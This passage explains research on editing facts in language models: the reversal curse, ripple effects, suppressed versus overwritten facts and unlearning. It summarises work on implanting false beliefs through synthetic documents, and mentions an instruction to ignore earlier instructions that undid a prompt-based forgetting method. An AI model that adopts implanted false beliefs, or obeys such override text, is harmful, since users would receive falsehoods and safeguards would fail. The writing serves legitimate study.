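The score of 50.0 is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. Where the scores were near zero, the model had not even partly learned the answers, at least when the name came first in training. When the researchers gave the model a description from that set, the correct name was no more likely than a random one.

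They tried other model sizes and a model from the Llama family, and increased the number of training documents from 3,000 to 40,000. They also added facts about other celebrities in both orders, so the model could learn that facts are reversible. None of this helped. A model can reverse a statement that is in its prompt, so the problem lies in what training stores.

Berglund and colleagues also tested facts that GPT-4 had learned in its original training. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it could name a parent 79% of the time. For the resulting 1,573 pairs of parent and child, they then asked who the parent's child was. GPT-4 got 33% right, even though a pair counted as correct if any of ten attempts succeeded. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals, but Llama models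 that hadn't been trained to avoid them had the same difficulty. The researchers suspect that the web mentions celebrities' parents mostly in sentences that start with the celebrity. They couldn't check this because they didn't have GPT-4's training data.

Whether a model can recall a fact in reverse depends partly on how it is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, whose training includes filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test on which Llama scored 0%. A modified training method called BICO raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained normally with the same amount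 of computation.

Golovneva and colleagues point out that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, because a few facts come up very often and most come up rarely. A rare fact may never appear in both orders. More text could still improve a model's scores by including more facts in both orders, so a recent model that names Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may have been trained on text that states the fact in that order. Reverse training also presents every fact in both orders, which makes the model answer more reliably but doesn't show that it has stored the fact once.

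### Two-step questions need a second copy

To complete "Barack's wife was born in", a model has to combine two facts, that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied how a transformer does this without writing out the intermediate step. They invented 2,000 entities, gave each one 20 random relations to others, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts. They also trained it on many two-step questions, all built from the same 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared in training only as single facts.

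After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99% of its training questions correctly but at most 9.2% of new two-step questions about the larger group of facts. Wang and colleagues kept training the model for around 50 times as long, and its accuracy on these new questions became almost perfect. Researchers call such late improvement grokking. On two-step questions about the other 5% of facts, accuracy was still zero after two million training steps, although the model had learned each of those facts individually.

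Causal tracing suggested that the lower layers, up to layer 5, looked up the first fact and produced Michelle, and that the layers above then looked up her year of birth. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights and runs once for each token, so by the time the model has produced Michelle, the layers that answer direct questions about her have already run. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of the fact, and training puts one there only if the fact has served as the second step of a training question. For the other 5% of facts, the lower layers still produced the right intermediate answer, but the upper layers had no copy of the fact needed for the second step.

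Storing each fact twice takes less storage than memorising every answer. The training data had 7.2 two-step questions for every fact in the larger group, so a model that memorised each answer separately would store 8.2 items per fact, counting the fact itself. A model that works the answers out needs only two copies of each fact. Wang and colleagues think this difference explains why the model eventually changes its method. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes part of this account. In its experiments, models used the same two-step path on familiar facts before and after grokking, and further training brought more memorised facts into that path.

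A network can answer some questions that combine two facts without storing a second copy of either. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to compare two people's ages, it looked up both ages at the same time in the lower layers and compared them in the upper ones. It also answered correctly about people whose ages had appeared in training only as single facts. The researchers could also improve two-step recall by making layers share weights, which made facts learned for the first step available for the second.

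These were small models trained on random facts. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), which used similar artificial data, also found that single facts carry over poorly to two-step questions. But it cautions that language models hold far richer knowledge and probably combine facts differently. An ordinary language model may also have seen the combined answer in its training text, in which case it doesn't need to look up either fact.

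### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) propose that a network can repeat a concept in many places even when this doesn't show in its answers. They call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network has several separate mechanisms where one would do, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect one another, such as when changing a person's hair color also alters the trees behind them. In the opposite case, a unified factored representation, the network has one mechanism for each concept and keeps unrelated concepts apart. Kumar and colleagues compare the first kind to copied-and-pasted code and the second to a program that defines each function once.

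Their main evidence is a pair of small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its color, so a single picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each unit's activations also form a picture, and these pictures show how the network builds up the image.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the program made altered copies of their networks, occasionally adding units or connections. This network draws a skull, though nobody was trying to breed one. Its ancestors' images became symmetrical long before they looked like a face, and later changes built on that symmetry. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues took a layered version of the first, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent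 to match every pixel, which produced a picture that looks identical.

Inside the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The units in the network trained by gradient descent instead show an irregular patchwork, and the left and right sides match only in the final layer.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opened or closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. Most changes kept the skull symmetric, as they should if both sides use the same weights. In the other network, changing a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke the symmetry. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) concludes more generally that two representations can produce the same outputs and still respond differently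 when changed.

The researchers chose examples that show each network at its best, but published all the others. They also considered whether the second network might look orderly if its units were combined into different directions, as the learned-features view would suggest. They tried other directions, and also changed many weights at once in random combinations. The Picbreeder network's images still varied in meaningful ways, and the other network's images still broke up.

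One objection is that results from a network trained on one small image are weak evidence about language models. Kumar and colleagues accept that the images are a toy case and that transformers differ in important ways. A network trained on a single picture of a skull is unlikely to learn what skulls have in common, but one trained on trillions of examples might. Their own examples from language models partly support the objection. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three attempts. GPT-4 got such sums right whatever the objects.

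They answer that more training data might cover up the separate mechanisms without merging them, and that the problem would then remain for subjects with little text. This is possible, but then correct answers can't count against the hypothesis. Testing it requires looking inside large models, where researchers have found mixed evidence. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The same feature was active in plain sums, in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, where the model seemed to add the volume number to the year before the journal was founded. Replacing it with a feature for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, so the model was using the feature to predict the year. Kumar and colleagues cite this model's arithmetic as evidence for their view, because it combines such features with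 rough estimates instead of following one general method. Even so, the model reuses at least this part of its method in very different contexts.

### Which repetition limits editing

The evidence suggests that a network can store the same information in several directions, at several layers, and separately for different contexts. Each kind of repetition causes a different problem for someone who wants to change a fact.

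Repetition is easiest to handle when a network stores a fact once in each direction, because each fact has only one reverse and the editor knows in advance what the second edit should be. To rename Washington, D.C., to Franklin, an editor could make one edit for "The capital of the United States is" and another for "Franklin is the capital of".

Repetition by context is harder to assess. Different wordings of a fact in one language seem to use mostly the same weights, since ROME's edits usually carry over to rewordings. Different languages are a problem, but an editor can list them and edit the fact in each, whereas nobody can list all the topics in which a fact might come up. If fractured storage of facts were common in large models, it would be the most serious limit on editing, because an editor could never be sure of having found every copy. So far the evidence for it comes mainly from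 small image networks and a few inconsistent answers.

Repetition across layers is better documented and more likely to limit current editing methods. ROME and MEMIT usually edit early to middle layers at the subject's name. But a two-step question, such as what year Barack Obama's wife was born, doesn't include Michelle Obama's name, so the model has to identify her before later layers retrieve her year of birth. An edit could therefore change the answer to every direct question about her year of birth but leave the answer to the two-step question unchanged.

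## Whether an edit changes what follows from the fact

Suppose someone edits a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the tower were there, it would be in Italy, most people nearby would speak Italian, and a driver from Berlin would go south over the Alps instead of west to reach it. Its height would stay the same, and Gustave Eiffel's company would still have built it. Researchers call the changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects. The standard scores for success, paraphrase and locality cover only the edited fact and facts about other subjects, so they don't measure ripple effects.

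### Questions one or two steps away

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test called RippleEdits to measure these changes. It contains 4,000 edits, half of them real facts recently added to Wikidata, with an average of about 19 to 27 questions per edit. They counted only edits that had succeeded, and only questions for which the model could already produce the other facts needed.

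They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, a method that trains a second network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a small, local change to the weights. The table gives the percentage of right answers from GPT-2 XL, with the question types applied to the tower:

| Question type | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The tower's country (now Italy) | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
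| Composition with a fact about the new answer | The language spoken in the tower's city (now Italian) | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Composition that starts from another subject | The city of Gustave Eiffel's best-known structure (now Rome) | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Other properties of the subject | The tower's height and builder (unchanged) | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

RippleEdits has two more question types. One uses another name for the subject, such as "La Tour Eiffel", and the edited models got at least 86.8% of these right. The other tests whether adding an answer removes existing ones. For example, an edit that adds a designer of the tower should leave the real designers in place.

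The last row of the table may be the most damaging. GPT-2 XL answered all these questions correctly before the edit but got more than 60% of them wrong afterward, even though they were about properties that the edit should not have affected. This fits the problem with ROME's key, which is the same for every question that begins with the tower's name.

On one measure, logical generalisation, ROME scored only 5.5% in GPT-J for facts about popular subjects, compared with 53.8% for randomly chosen facts. Cohen and colleagues suggest that more facts depend on a popular subject, so editing a fact about one has more consequences.

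They also sorted 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and method. After ROME edits to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, only 20.5% of the failures repeated the old answer. Another 45% were something like "unknown", and the rest were other wrong answers or unrelated text. So when such a model fails to give Italy as the tower's country, its output is more likely to be something like "unknown" than "France".

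The same LLaMA model did much better when its weights were left unchanged and the prompt began with "Imagine that" and stated the new fact. Its average score was 29 points higher than with ROME. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences from the stated fact, so weak reasoning can't explain all of ROME's failures.

### Longer chains of facts

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, used questions that depend on two to four facts. An example is "What language do people speak in the country where the Eiffel Tower is?", which requires the tower's city, the city's country and the country's language. They included only chains in which GPT-J knew every unedited fact, and they changed between one and four facts per chain. They asked each question in three wordings and counted it as right if the model got any of them right. The table gives the results for GPT-J:

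| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chain questions right | Right when the model writes out its steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | n/a | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Ordinary training on the new facts | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

GPT-J was weak at these questions even before editing, so 40.5% is a fairer standard than 100%. The edited models fell far below it. For real changes, such as a new head of government, MEND did better, but ROME and MEMIT did even worse. After editing with ROME, GPT-J recalled every one of those edits but answered only 0.3% of the chain questions, compared with 34.3% before.

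One likely reason is that later layers may need their own copy of a fact to use it as the second step in answering a question. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore scores questions separately by whether the edited fact comes first or second, and repeats edits in different layers. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts.

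Zhong and colleagues proposed leaving the weights alone and keeping the new facts in a separate list. In their program, MeLLo, the model breaks a question into smaller ones, answers each from memory, then checks its answer against the closest entry in the list. With GPT-J, this got 38.9% of the questions right when the list held the edits for a single chain, but 14.2% when it held those for 3,000 chains. With GPT-3.5 and facts that had really changed, the score fell only from 91.1% to 85.5% as the list grew to 1,868 edits. MeLLo works more like a database than an edit to a network, since someone can correct or delete an entry without affecting the others.

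### Effects that no one wrote a question for

A written test can detect only the damage its writer thought to check for. Questions about the tower's height and builder would not detect a change in the model's answers about steel bridges. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations between facts in the model's internal representations, which don't always match the connections a person would expect.

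Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, test these representations directly. They take a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and add random noise to the vectors for the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. The result needn't correspond to any sentence, but it lies close to the original prompt. They run it through the model before and after the edit and compare the final vectors:

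stability = cos(h_before, h_after)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and it equals 1 if they point in the same direction. The researchers made 6,000 such inputs from prompts in CounterFact, and no one had to write or label any questions.

On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit's edits succeeded 99.6% of the time, and its locality score was 70.1, compared with 78.7 for the unedited model. Its stability, on a scale where 100 means no change, was only 67.7 on the noisy inputs and 75.6 on related ordinary text. MEMIT's stability scores were 65.3 and 67.9, respectively. To reduce this instability, Liu and colleagues propose adding a penalty during the edit for changing the model's predictions on the noisy inputs.

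The test doesn't distinguish correct changes from errors. Some of the noisy inputs probably still represent the Eiffel Tower to the model, and if the edit moves the tower to Rome, the model's answers to those inputs should change. A low score therefore shows that an edit had wide effects, but not how many of them were errors.

### Working out the consequences in conversation

The low scores on RippleEdits and MQuAKE came mostly from older models that had to complete a sentence directly. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues reported much better results when they asked newer models chain questions in ordinary chat messages. They edited the models with the same older methods and used a separate language model to score, from 0 to 100, how well each answer agreed with the new fact. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 after ROME edits, 60.8 after MEMIT, 49.6 after ordinary training and 43.0 after MEND. The unedited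 model scored 6.4, so the new answers came from the edits.

The ROME-edited model reasoned step by step on 81.3% of the questions it got right, much as it did before editing. When asked which language is spoken near the tower, such a model might first write that the tower is in Rome, then use its stored facts about Rome to answer. The edit only has to supply the answer to a direct question about the tower's location, which ROME does well. Writing out the steps had helped GPT-J much less, and MEMIT's scores rose steadily from the weakest of the four models to the strongest, which suggests that the benefit depends on the model's reasoning ability.

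Most answers received either full marks or none. With ROME, the answers from Qwen3.5-9B averaged 65.8 out of 100, with 56.7% receiving full marks and 24.2% receiving none. In many cases the model didn't use the new fact.

Step-by-step reasoning also helps only if the model recalls the edited fact. The reversal curse suggests that an edit that changes the answer to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" may not change the answer to "What are the main sights in Paris?", which doesn't mention the tower. Edits to the newer models also damaged the subject's other properties. In direct completions about these properties, the new answer outranked the right one in 51% to 67% of cases after a ROME edit, and somewhat more often after a MEMIT edit.

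### What a single edit leaves open

Ye and colleagues argue that edits generalise unpredictably for a mathematical reason. An edit specifies the answer to one question, but infinitely many settings of the weights would produce that answer, and they can produce different answers to everything else. Which setting results depends on the editing method, including details that its designers may not have considered important. For example, reducing the step size of MEMIT's gradient descent from 0.5 to 0.01 made the new answer intrude less on other questions than it did with MEMIT-LTI, a more elaborate version designed to prevent such intrusions.

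Philosophers have long studied a similar problem, called belief revision, of how someone should change their other beliefs after learning something new. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that knowledge editing inherits this problem. One of their examples is learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are from the same country. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the new fact doesn't determine which.

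The edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome has the same difficulty. The tower could have been moved there from Paris, in which case it was still the centerpiece of the 1889 World's Fair in Paris, or built in Rome from the start, in which case the fair had some other centerpiece. The edit also doesn't specify whether "Rome" means the Italian capital or the city in Georgia. A test of ripple effects can safely include a question about the tower's country only if everyone agrees which Rome is meant, and a question about the fair has no single right answer.

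Philosophers have proposed general rules for such cases. A classical theory of belief revision recommends giving up the beliefs that explain and inform the least. David Lewis proposed asking what is true in the possible world most similar to the actual one where the new fact holds. But people disagree about which beliefs explain the most and which worlds are most similar. The right conclusion can also depend on what someone believed beforehand, so a researcher may need to know a model's other beliefs before calling its response to an edit irrational.

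Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has one set of beliefs to revise. Its training text comes from many authors who contradict one another, and it may imitate different authors in different contexts. If an edit works in one context and fails in another, the cause could be the editing method, an inconsistent model, or a model that accurately imitates inconsistent people. They add that most tests replace true facts with false ones, although the practical aim is usually to correct errors, which earlier work found to be harder.

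### Comparison with an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world to get a test with definite right answers. They took people, places and other items from Wikidata and decided how some of their properties depend on others. For example, where a person studied affects their likely occupation, and their birthplace affects their likely citizenship. They generated a large set of partly unreliable sentences about this world, trained a transformer on them from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. The Bayesian model updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory, so its answers after a new fact can serve as the standard for correct answers.

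Suppose the new fact is that a certain person studied at a school of architecture. The probability that this person is an architect should become

P(architect) = P(school) · P(architect | school) + P(not school) · P(architect | not school)

Suppose that, because some sentences are wrong, the Bayesian model gives the new fact a probability of only 90%. If 60% of the school's graduates are architects and 5% of other people are, the probability that the person is an architect is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 55%. A language model that now names the right school but leaves the probability of "architect" at 5% has learned the fact but has not updated what follows from it.

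The edited language models generalised badly to related facts, and their probabilities consistently differed from those of the Bayesian model. This is stronger evidence than a low score on RippleEdits, because disputed answers can't explain the result. However, the test has right answers only because the researchers decided how the properties depend on one another. It also used simple sentences and models trained only on them, so it doesn't show how well a modern chatbot would work out the same consequences step by step.

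### Training on documents that take the fact for granted

Describing the changed world in more detail removes much of the uncertainty. Synthetic document finetuning, the main rival to direct editing, is based on this idea. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which a false fact is true, including its background and some of its consequences. For the Eiffel Tower, the description could include when and why the tower moved. A language model then wrote tens of thousands of news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents set in that world.

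For each fact, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, using small add-on matrices and standard next-token prediction. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a special label in front of each synthetic document. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.

They compared this with two other methods, prompting and direct editing with AlphaEdit. For prompting, a language model wrote 20 versions of a persuasive instruction and the researchers used the best one. For AlphaEdit, they broke each description into single-sentence facts.

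Slocum and colleagues wanted to know how closely the implanted facts behaved like knowledge from ordinary training, which they call belief depth. They measured it in three ways:

- **Generality** is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. After teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
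- **Robustness** is whether the model keeps to the fact under challenge. They told it that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that stated the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.
- **Internal representation** is whether the model's activations for the fact resemble those for true statements. They tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by the activations.

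AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often got the model to accept one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest. Prompting did well on generality, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. Document training did well on generality and held up under challenge, and its models sometimes tried to persuade their debate opponent that the fact was true. Letting a reasoning model trained this way think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, didn't consistently weaken its belief.

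The comparison somewhat favors document training. AlphaEdit is designed for short facts, whereas the researchers wanted to implant whole stories. The documents may also have stated some of the consequences covered by the tests, so the model needn't have inferred all of them. This hardly matters to someone who wants to change a model's behavior, but it means that the method partly handles ripple effects by stating many of the consequences in advance. It also takes tens of thousands of documents to make the kind of change that ROME is meant to make in seconds.

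### Facts that were too implausible

The 24 false facts fell into four groups according to how plausible they were. In a stricter test of internal representation, Slocum and colleagues put 20 false facts and 20 true ones into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, by document training. They then trained a probe specifically to tell the implanted false facts from true statements, and tested it on a fact that it hadn't seen. The table shows where the probe failed:

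| Type of false fact | Example | Facts the probe missed |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | All |
| An event before then | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | 3 of 5 |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | None |
| An egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | None |

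This probe couldn't distinguish the more plausible facts from true ones, but it detected the others. The model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a detected fact, because the probe may respond to other traces of the training. For instance, the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

The models' behavior gives clearer evidence that they did not fully adopt egregious facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to find errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome would probably also count as egregious, since so much of the training text places it in Paris. These results suggest that even training on thousands of documents might produce a model that gives directions to Rome but answers, when challenged, that the tower is in Paris.

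A version that uses fewer documents per fact trains a model to accept facts stated in its prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, with the fact stated before each document. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the trained model gave up the facts more easily in an argument than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

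### The reply that people are inconsistent too

People also don't work out every consequence of what they learn. Someone may know that a friend has moved to Rome and still suggest meeting for lunch in Paris. Hase and colleagues point out that this can be rational, because working out everything that follows from each surprise would leave no time for anything else. *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, an ICLR Blogposts essay without experiments, also notes that human beliefs can be modular and inconsistent.

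The reply is a good answer to anyone who demands that an edited model be perfectly coherent. It also makes the results from chat more relevant, because people often notice a consequence only when a question makes them think about it, and a model that works out the tower's country when asked is doing roughly the same thing.

It doesn't excuse the other failures. A person who hears that a friend has moved doesn't become unsure of the friend's height, but GPT-2 XL lost most of its right answers about an edited subject's other properties. Hase and colleagues also cite evidence that language models are much less coherent than people. A person who forgets about the move can correct the mistake and remember the move next time, while a model with fixed weights will repeat the mistake for every user whenever the same question comes up.

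## Whether the old fact is removed or only suppressed

After an edit, a model may say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but that answer doesn't show whether the weights have lost "Paris" or still hold it beneath a stronger signal for "Rome". To find out, researchers damage the edit, reword the question or train the model further, and then check whether the model answers "Paris" again.

### Overwriting, suppressing and bypassing

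An edit can produce the new answer in three ways, and each predicts a different result when someone disturbs it:

| Type of change | What happened to "Paris" | What a disturbance should do |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | The weights no longer hold it | The model becomes unsure or names various cities, with no special preference for Paris |
| Suppressing | The weights still hold it, but a stronger signal favors Rome | Weakening that signal brings back "Paris", although nobody supplied it again |
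| Bypassing | The weights are as they were, and "Rome" comes from something outside them, such as an instruction in the prompt | Removing or overriding the instruction brings back "Paris" at once |

In the earlier example, six layers each add one point for Paris and an edited seventh adds ten for Rome, so the old fact is only suppressed. If damage cuts the ten points to four, Paris wins by six to four. If the edit had overwritten the fact, the six layers would add nothing for Paris, and the same damage would only weaken the preference for Rome.

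Bypassing is the easiest of these to recognise. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that methods which intervene only while a model is running preserve its general ability but may leave the underlying representation intact. *DUET* (2026) reports a model that scored 40.0 on questions about Harry Potter, but only 4.5 when its prompt began with a text designed to make it act as if it had forgotten the stories. Adding an instruction to ignore earlier instructions brought the score back up to 37.6. Another version, trained to behave this way without the text, scored 6.0, and the same instruction raised its score only to 7.3. The test doesn't show whether that version's weights still hold the stories.

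### One mask that undoes many edits

Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, disturbed edits made with ROME and MEMIT by deleting some of the edited weights. They chose which ones to delete with a mask K, a table of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix Ŵ:

masked W = Ŵ ⊙ K

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each weight by the mask entry in the same position. A 1 keeps the edited weight, and a 0 sets it to zero rather than restoring its value from before the edit.

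The researchers trained a single mask on many edits. For each edit, they put its matrix into the model, applied the shared mask and let gradient descent adjust only the mask, to make this loss small:

loss = β · D + max(0, r − 0.1) + max(0, 3 − log(P_old / P_new))

D measures how far the masked model's predictions differ from the original model's, and β sets how much this difference counts. The second term adds a penalty when r, the share of weights deleted, exceeds 10%. The third term falls to zero once the old answer is about 20 times as likely as the new one. During training, the mask's entries can take any value between 0 and 1, and the researchers round them to 0 or 1 at the end.

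For ROME, they trained the mask on 3,000 single edits from CounterFact and tested it on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, they used one batch of 1,000 edits for training and another for testing, and masked only one of the edited layers. Before masking, the edited models preferred the old answer at most 7.2% of the time. The table shows how often they preferred it afterward, and how often their top word for an unseen edit matched the original model's:

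| Method | Model | Weights deleted in the layer | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed | Original top word restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

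The abstract summarises these results as reversing 80% of training edits and over 70% of unseen ones, although ROME on Qwen falls slightly short of 70% on unseen edits. A reversal rate of around 80% may be close to the maximum, because GPT-2 XL preferred the true answer in only about 78% of CounterFact records when Meng and colleagues tested it before any edit.

The results for unseen edits matter most because the mask can't contain their old answers. The same zeros and ones would have to restore "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower and "radium" for an edit that changes Marie Curie's discovery to krypton. The old answers must therefore come from the rest of the network. The mask only has to weaken something that all the edits have in common, and the model then answers from what it still stores about each subject. The ROME mask also worked on ten kinds of relation absent from its training, reversing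 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama.

Kholmovaia and colleagues think the edits share an exaggerated signal that draws too much attention in later layers. In GPT-2 XL, the layer ROME edited contributed 35 times as much to the new answer as it normally did to the original one. Attention in later layers then added far more support for the new answer than usual, while the later MLP layers behaved much as before. The model gave the new answer an average probability of 87%, compared with only 4.5% for the original answer before the edit. The mask removed most of the extra support from attention.

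To test whether edits need this mechanism, the researchers kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%. This suggests that ROME can't easily insert a fact another way, though blocking a tenth of a layer would probably interfere with any method that has to rewrite that layer.

The evidence that the old answers survive is stronger than the evidence for the attention mechanism, which comes from only two models. The mask must work partly by cutting original weights that carry the edit's signal, because ROME had changed the weights at the deleted positions by only about a tenth as much as it had on average. But a cruder test also suggests that the old answers survive, since deleting the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most reversed over 90% of edits.

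*One Mask to Rule Them All* also argues that suppression explains why edits fail to carry over to related facts, but this can be only part of the explanation. If it were the whole explanation, a model that failed a related question should usually give the old answer, but this happened in only about a fifth of the ROME failures that Cohen and colleagues sorted. *One Mask to Rule Them All* also tests only ROME and MEMIT, leaving newer methods such as AlphaEdit for later work.

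### Giving the new answer without choosing it

Changing the form of a question disturbs an edit without changing the weights. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, each replacing the model's answer with a different one from a standard dataset. For example, the model had named Aubert as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit changed this to John Russell Hind. They then asked the model to rely on its own knowledge and choose between the old and new answers. Some versions also let it answer that it was uncertain.

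They call it surface compliance when a model writes the new answer in reply to an open question but doesn't choose it from the options. They tested AlphaEdit, RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to work out its changes to the weights, and UltraEdit, which needs no training of its own. The table gives the percentage of facts for which the model gave the new answer:

| Editor | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer |
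|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 |

After RLEdit, the model usually wrote the new answer but chose it only slightly more often than the unedited model did. AlphaEdit showed no such gap, so surface compliance depends on the editor. But AlphaEdit changed the model's predictions on unrelated questions more than the other two editors did, and the model's scores on general tests fell as the number of edits grew.

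Gu and colleagues also put short passages in the prompt before asking the model to choose between the old and new answers. When a passage supported the old answer, the model chose the new one 15.9% of the time after RLEdit and 14.5% after UltraEdit, about as often as the unedited model (14.0%). When a passage supported the new answer, all three models chose it about 89% of the time. A few sentences in the prompt affected the choice far more than either editor's changes to the weights. Even an irrelevant passage halved how often the model chose the new answer after RLEdit, to 21.9%, but it affected the unedited model about as much, so the edit didn't cause this sensitivity.

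The researchers then made a second edit, replacing each new answer with a false one, and a third that tried to restore the new answer. The third edit worked less well than the first. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the new answer 79.4% of the time after the first edit and 56.8% after the third. Gu and colleagues conclude that earlier edits leave traces that later ones don't remove.

This test is less direct than deleting weights. It shows the model its old answer, which may itself make that answer more likely, so a failure may mean only that the edit doesn't cover this form of question. A success doesn't prove that the edit overwrote the old fact either, because a suppressed fact can stay hidden in both forms of the question.

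### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Unlearning raises the same problem. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes editing and unlearning as the same task with different intended outputs. Editing is meant to produce a particular new answer, while unlearning is meant to produce a neutral prediction that no longer favors the old one. In the paper's tests on 13 models, editing often changed related facts by mistake, while unlearning mostly failed to spread beyond the targeted fact.

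Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. One of their examples is the year in which the World Health Organization was founded. It was 1948, but it could have been 1949. If unlearning really removes the year, the weights should come out the same whichever year was true:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the true answer. I is the mutual information, the number of bits of information the weights contain about the answer.

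Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a retraining test. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of separate historical events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. The retraining can't teach the model the remaining facts, since they aren't in the retraining data. If the model answers correctly on those facts again, the weights must still have held them, and the retraining must have undone a general tendency to suppress them.

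They measured the result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For example, if the original model gets 80% right and the unlearned one gets 72%, the recovery rate is 90%. A model can guess some multiple-choice answers correctly, so the rate doesn't fall to zero even when none of the knowledge is left.

Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One of the other two raises the loss on the unwanted facts while lowering it on other text, and the second trains the model on random wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method that largely preserved the model's other abilities. Even when much stronger unlearning badly damaged those abilities, retraining still brought back many of the facts.

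The results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers had recently taught the model. RMU again mostly hid the facts, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was under 35%, close to chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that recently added knowledge is more superficial and easier to reverse. Studies that remove invented facts, as Kwon and colleagues did with their invented authors, may therefore make removal look easier than it is for knowledge from ordinary training.

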